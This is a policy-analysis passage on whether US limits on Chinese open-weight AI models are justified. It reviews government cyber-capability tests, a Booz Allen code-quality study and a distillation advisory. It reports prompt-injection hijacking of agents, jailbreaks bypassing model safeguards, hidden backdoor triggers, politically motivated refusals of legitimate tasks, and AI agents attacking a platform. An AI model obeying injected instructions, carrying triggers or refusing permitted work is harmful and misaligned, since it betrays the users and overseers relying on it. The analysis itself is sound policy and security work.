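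The first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". In the Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees say they examined whether American policy spares companies from having to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Cotton writes more bluntly that a ban on contractors' use of Chinese models would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". He also wants foreign customers to build on American models so that the United States can set "standards, norms, and dependencies", although the committees accuse China of seeking such dependence.

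The panel that rejected the American clean-energy bonus would have found many passages to quote in this record. But the commercial findings are also part of the security argument, because a low price leads more companies to adopt a risky product, which increases the risk. Support for American open-weight models doesn't restrict anyone, and if it worked, companies would have less reason to use Chinese models and the government less reason to ban them.

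The proposals also treat allies better than the bonus did. The bonus excluded Canadian steel, whereas a rule against models from "foreign adversary" countries leaves French, Korean and Japanese developers free to compete. That would be a large gap in the rule if Congress wanted only to protect American developers.

Low prices alone are a weaker justification for limits. The committees say that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidized computing. Trade law lets governments offset subsidies on goods with an extra import duty of roughly the same amount, but it has no similar remedy for services, and customs officers can't collect a duty on a free download. A government might therefore be tempted to present a complaint about prices as one about security.

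Competitors have also supplied some of the evidence. Gizmodo points out that an earlier House report on DeepSeek cited testimony from OpenAI. Those running the new investigation consulted leading AI developers. Relying on competitors is hard to avoid because few others know how to test such models, but it makes independent tests more valuable.

Of all these measures, the DHS order shows the least evidence of protectionism. The department cited a risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) shows that the order was nearly three months old when the news came out. Chen's *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that this was a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model.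 The release may have affected when DHS published the order, but the order can't have been a response to it.

The administration's plans for private companies are more ambiguous. The Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules on Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who favored lighter regulation blocked them. Supporters of the rules regained influence partly because the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 was both better at hacking than earlier Chinese models and a stronger competitor, so the timing is consistent with either a safety motive or a protectionist one.

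### Tests of what the models can do

The evidence about Chinese models concerns two dangers. An attacker might use a model against other people, or a model might harm the company that uses it, for example by writing insecure code. Most of the government tests measure the first danger.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model earns points for each stage it reaches toward taking control. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 38.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

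Later in July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 24 percent. The GLM-5.2 score is slightly above CAISI's earlier figure, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which is running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models reached it in 20 of 41 cases on average.

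The two institutes also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. But the network had no defenders, and the testers had built it so that an attack was possible.

These comparisons were soon out of date. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that CAISI found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. The researchers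 also used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but two organizations without that interest found something similar. The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

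This is better evidence than Europe had about beef hormones, because it concerns named model versions and comes from testers in three countries. It still doesn't show how much the models increase the number of successful attacks. The committees mention that someone broke into several large South Korean banks this fall with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An investigator would want to know whether the attacker could have done the same with a different model.

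Even if the answer is no, limiting which models American companies use would hardly help, because anyone in the world can download GLM-5.3 whether or not DoorDash uses a Chinese model to answer its customers. Justifying an American ban on using Chinese models would require evidence of the other danger, that the models harm the people or companies using them.

An attacker can try to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email it reads. In CAISI's tests, publicly known attacks of this kind never succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. A cautious company might prefer the American models for this reason, but the results give no sign that Z.ai sabotaged GLM-5.2.

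#### Is the comparison fair?

CAISI's tests of safeguards compare open models with closed ones as much as Chinese models with American ones. The American models ran with their developers' filters on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service, and acknowledges that testing the online service might give different results. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks to develop a working attack, though it refused most openly malicious requests. This setup makes sense for judging a model that people download. But an American open-weight model would also lack its developer's filters, and CAISI's comparison included none.

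CAISI switched off the American models' filters in its ability tests so that it could measure the most each model could do. That is the right choice for comparing abilities, but it means ordinary customers could not get the results the American models achieved.

#### The advisory on copying

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, of "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. They say these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through proxies that hid who was asking. The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers their models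 give suspected copiers and share information.

The agencies say DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. The discrepancy may be a slip and wouldn't disprove the accusation, but an expert appointed by a panel would ask about it.

The agencies' main complaint is that copying threatens American technological leadership. Copying may well be wrong, and a sanction on firms that do it, as in the April bill, would at least fit the offense. But training a chatbot on stolen answers doesn't make it more dangerous to an airline that uses it. Copying would matter for safety if it transferred a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and the agencies would need evidence about the resulting models to show that.

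### Do Chinese models write worse code for Americans?

In his letter, Cotton makes the most alarming claim about danger to users, which is that Chinese models "generate lower quality, more vulnerable code when the user is American". He cites a study by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does a lot of work for the US government.

In May 2026 Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. It asked them to write, check or change code for various imaginary users. In one test, each model built an administrator's console, first for an unspecified user and then for a US government agency. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) reports these changes in the vulnerability score when the user was the agency:

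- Qwen3-Coder, from Alibaba, rose by 130 percent.
- The models from DeepSeek and MiniMax rose too, one by 20 percent and the other by 5.
- Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, did not change.
- Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 18 percent.

The claim became broader as people repeated it. Booz Allen compared a government agency with an unspecified user, not Americans with everyone else, and one of the four Chinese models showed no effect. Cotton was especially worried about Cursor's coding agent, which defense companies use and which he says is based on Kimi. But Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, lower than Claude's.

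The study also doesn't clearly show that nationality is the cause. It tested only one American model, so it can't show how much American models differ from one another. The four Chinese models ranged from no change to 130 percent, while the gap between Kimi and Claude was 18 points. Booz Allen also ran the test with a Chinese government agency, but the published chart leaves out the result. If Qwen3-Coder also writes worse code for Beijing, perhaps because any mention of a government makes it attempt something more complicated, the result would be a defect rather than a threat.

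According to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, the researchers scored only 1,016 of their 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. The scored runs amount to about 200 per model, spread over many tasks and imaginary users. The appendix cites earlier research by the security firm CrowdStrike in which politically sensitive words also affected average code quality, so the effect may be real for some models.

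Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof the flaws were deliberate, and that it saw no models inserting backdoors. It still recommends banning the Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and making American ones "the global default". It also advertises its ability to test such models.

The study's evidence on refusals is more convincing. The researchers wrote pairs of tasks that differed mainly in whether they concerned China or Russia, such as a tool to detect Chinese hackers and one to detect Russian hackers. Chinese models tended to refuse the Chinese version and do the Russian one, and sometimes recited official Chinese positions. (The researchers write in the appendix that the models did so "in all cases", but the highest refusal rate on their chart is 80 percent.) This shows that Chinese political rules can affect how a model treats an American user, but refusing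 to build a website for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, is very different from sabotaging a power company.

### What hosting a model in the United States would solve

A company that uses DeepSeek's own app may send its data to China, but one that runs the weights on an isolated American server does not. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so this second option is available, at least to organizations with some money and expertise. It is more work for the user, who must also control access, keep logs and test for weaknesses, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

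| Risk | If an American company runs the model itself | What could reduce the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaches China | Removed, if the model has no outside connection | Monitoring of network traffic |
| The developer alters or withdraws the model | Removed for the downloaded version, but new versions may stop | A second model kept ready |
| Hidden behavior in the weights | Remains | Testing, and keeping the model out of sensitive systems |
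| Insecure code | Remains | Security testing of all code |
| Political censorship | Remains | Disclosure, and other models for affected tasks |
| Attackers use the model against others | Unaffected | Better defenses |

Hidden behavior is the hardest risk to deal with. A developer could train a model to act normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and testers who don't know the phrase might never trigger the hidden behavior. Cotton is right that auditing gives limited assurance, though that is true of American models too.

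Testing works better for insecure code, because testers can examine the code without understanding the model. According to Booz Allen's appendix, security testing caught the flaws that standard code review missed. Requiring all code for sensitive systems to pass such tests would be a less restrictive alternative to limiting the models, and would also catch mistakes by American models and human programmers.

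Requiring companies to disclose a model's origin would restrict trade less than the other options. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can download a model, rename it and pass it on inside other products without telling anyone where it came from. An AI bill of materials would let a hospital or bank find out which models it is using. Disclosure doesn't make a dangerous model safe, but no government could enforce a narrower ban without it, and it would make removing a model later much cheaper. The requirement should cover models from every country, because customers may also want to avoid an American model with a known flaw.

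Dependence is partly a commercial concern, but it can also be a security concern. The committees say some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Open weights offer some protection against this. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT license, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the company can't remotely delete copies on customers' servers. Customers of Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed American model, had no such protection in June, when a government order led to an 18-day shutdown.

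A limit confined to sensitive uses would deal with hidden behavior where it could do the most harm. A secret trigger in a model that controls a power plant or writes software for weapons could cause a disaster before anyone noticed, while the same flaw in a model that summarizes restaurant reviews may at worst produce some odd summaries. The committees' proposal for critical infrastructure is therefore easier to defend than a ban on all private use, provided that "sensitive functions" isn't expanded to cover uses such as a power company's recruitment chatbot.

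A broad American ban would also make defense harder, because law-abiding defenders would lose access to Chinese open-weight models while criminals kept using them. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, The Decoder reports. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders.

The reported plan to make American hosts liable seems especially badly designed. Hosting the models in the United States keeps users' data out of China, so a rule that scared off American hosts would discourage the safest way to use them. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that too much regulatory risk for the big cloud companies would "drive startups to sketchier providers". He was describing a strategy he expected and called "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), which would create just enough legal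 risk to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models without a formal ban.

### Would an American model get the same treatment?

Many complaints about GLM-5.3 apply to any open-weight model, because users can remove the safety controls from all of them, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) and CAISI point out. The committees say removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. Yet they also want the United States to build open-weight models that can compete with Chinese ones.

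If an American company released the weights of a model as good at hacking as a Chinese one, criminals in any country could use it, and the harm to victims would be the same. A government that called the Chinese model too dangerous to allow but celebrated the American one would be in the same position as Congress when it banned clove cigarettes but exempted menthols.

The U.S. government has not yet had the chance to favor an American open-weight model over an equally capable Chinese one, because CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. American developers limit access to their best hacking models, and the Commerce Department was not lenient toward Anthropic's in June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with strong cyber skills in general, not just Chinese ones. The government's consistency will be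 tested when an American open-weight model catches up. Congress could prepare by setting a capability threshold above which any developer, American or foreign, must have outsiders test a model before releasing its weights.

Control by a foreign state is a relevant difference for some of the other risks. The Chinese government could order a developer to hide a trigger in its next model, hand over data from its online service or cut off foreign customers. The refusals Booz Allen recorded suggest official rules already shape what Chinese models do. The committees also note that Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to companies considered a security concern. The American government could pressure American developers too, but an American agency has less reason to fear that.

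Booz Allen also argues that an American ban on Chinese models would be "symmetric", because China keeps American models off its own market. That may be a fair point in a trade negotiation, but it isn't a safety argument, because a Chinese model doesn't become more dangerous when China blocks ChatGPT.

### Which limits are justified?

The ban on DeepSeek in government agencies is justified because agencies hold sensitive information, the order names one company, and it allows exceptions. Its weakest part is the rule on other companies' products, because a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an isolated American server doesn't send information to China. DHS could answer that agencies can't easily check how every supplier has set up its product, and that any hidden behavior in the model would remain on an American server. That answer is good for now, but it would be much weaker if the government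 had an AI bill of materials and a reliable way to certify isolated systems. Agencies should then be able to get exceptions routinely.

A ban on all Chinese models in government is harder to support with evidence about each model, and the No Adversarial AI Act would require little or no such evidence. But governments have wide freedom over what they buy, and espionage against an agency could do lasting damage. Opponents can fairly say that taxpayers would pay more for models that may be no safer. If independent tests over several years found no hidden behavior in Chinese models and no difference between the code they write for Americans and for other users, Congress would have reason to list particular models instead of countries.

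For contractors, the limit should depend on the work. A company should not write software for fighter jets with a model that the government distrusts. The committees' proposal, as Smalley describes it, covers federal contract work, so it may leave contractors free to use Chinese models for other purposes. Cotton's "government-wide ban on contractor use" might also stop that company from using Kimi for unrelated tasks, such as planning canteen menus. Supporters of the wider ban would say that programmers move code and tools between projects, so code from a Chinese model could reach government work even if the model were banned there. If audits showed that this happens often, the wider ban would be easier to defend. If contractors could keep separate systems, as they already do for classified work, the wider ban would look more like the "demand signal" that Cotton described. Booz Allen's experiment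 should also be repeated with five or six American models and the imaginary Chinese agency. A clear difference between the two countries' models would strengthen the case for a ban, while a mixed result would favor testing all code instead.

A ban on all private use would fail the necessity test. Hosting the models in the United States addresses data leaks, security testing catches much of the insecure code, and limiting sensitive uses addresses the worst consequences of hidden behavior. The ban would do almost nothing about criminal attacks, the best-proven danger. It would also give American developers many customers who had preferred a cheaper product.

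The alternatives to a ban don't fully answer one argument for it. Huawei's equipment also looked tolerable while it was spreading, and by the time the government was sure it wanted the equipment gone, removal cost billions. Software could be even harder to remove because nobody knows where it is. In a hypothetical example, replacing Chinese models would cost American companies $2 billion today and $20 billion in five years. Acting now would then save money on average if the chance of eventually having to remove the models was above 10 percent. That threshold would be somewhat higher after counting the savings from five years of cheaper models. Many security officials would probably put the chance above it.

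But this argument depends on removal becoming much harder, and disclosure would prevent part of that. A company that knows which of its products contain Qwen, and has tried another model in each, could switch in months. It would make sense to require this of important companies first and see whether it works. Finding a deliberate trigger in a widely used Chinese model would change the answer at once, at least for that developer's models. So would good evidence that companies can't trace the models they use even when the law requires it.

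Informal pressure is worse than a narrow written rule, even though it restricts less on paper. If officials only hint that companies using Chinese models may regret it, there is no stated danger to compare with the evidence, no scope to check and no date for a review. A foreign government can complain to the WTO about an unwritten policy, but it first has to prove that the policy exists. The administration could defend warnings as the mildest tool available, and that defense would be fair for a warning that named a model, a version and a tested flaw. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models in 2025. With the models changing that quickly, companies will soon learn very little from a warning about "Chinese AI" that doesn't say which model officials tested.
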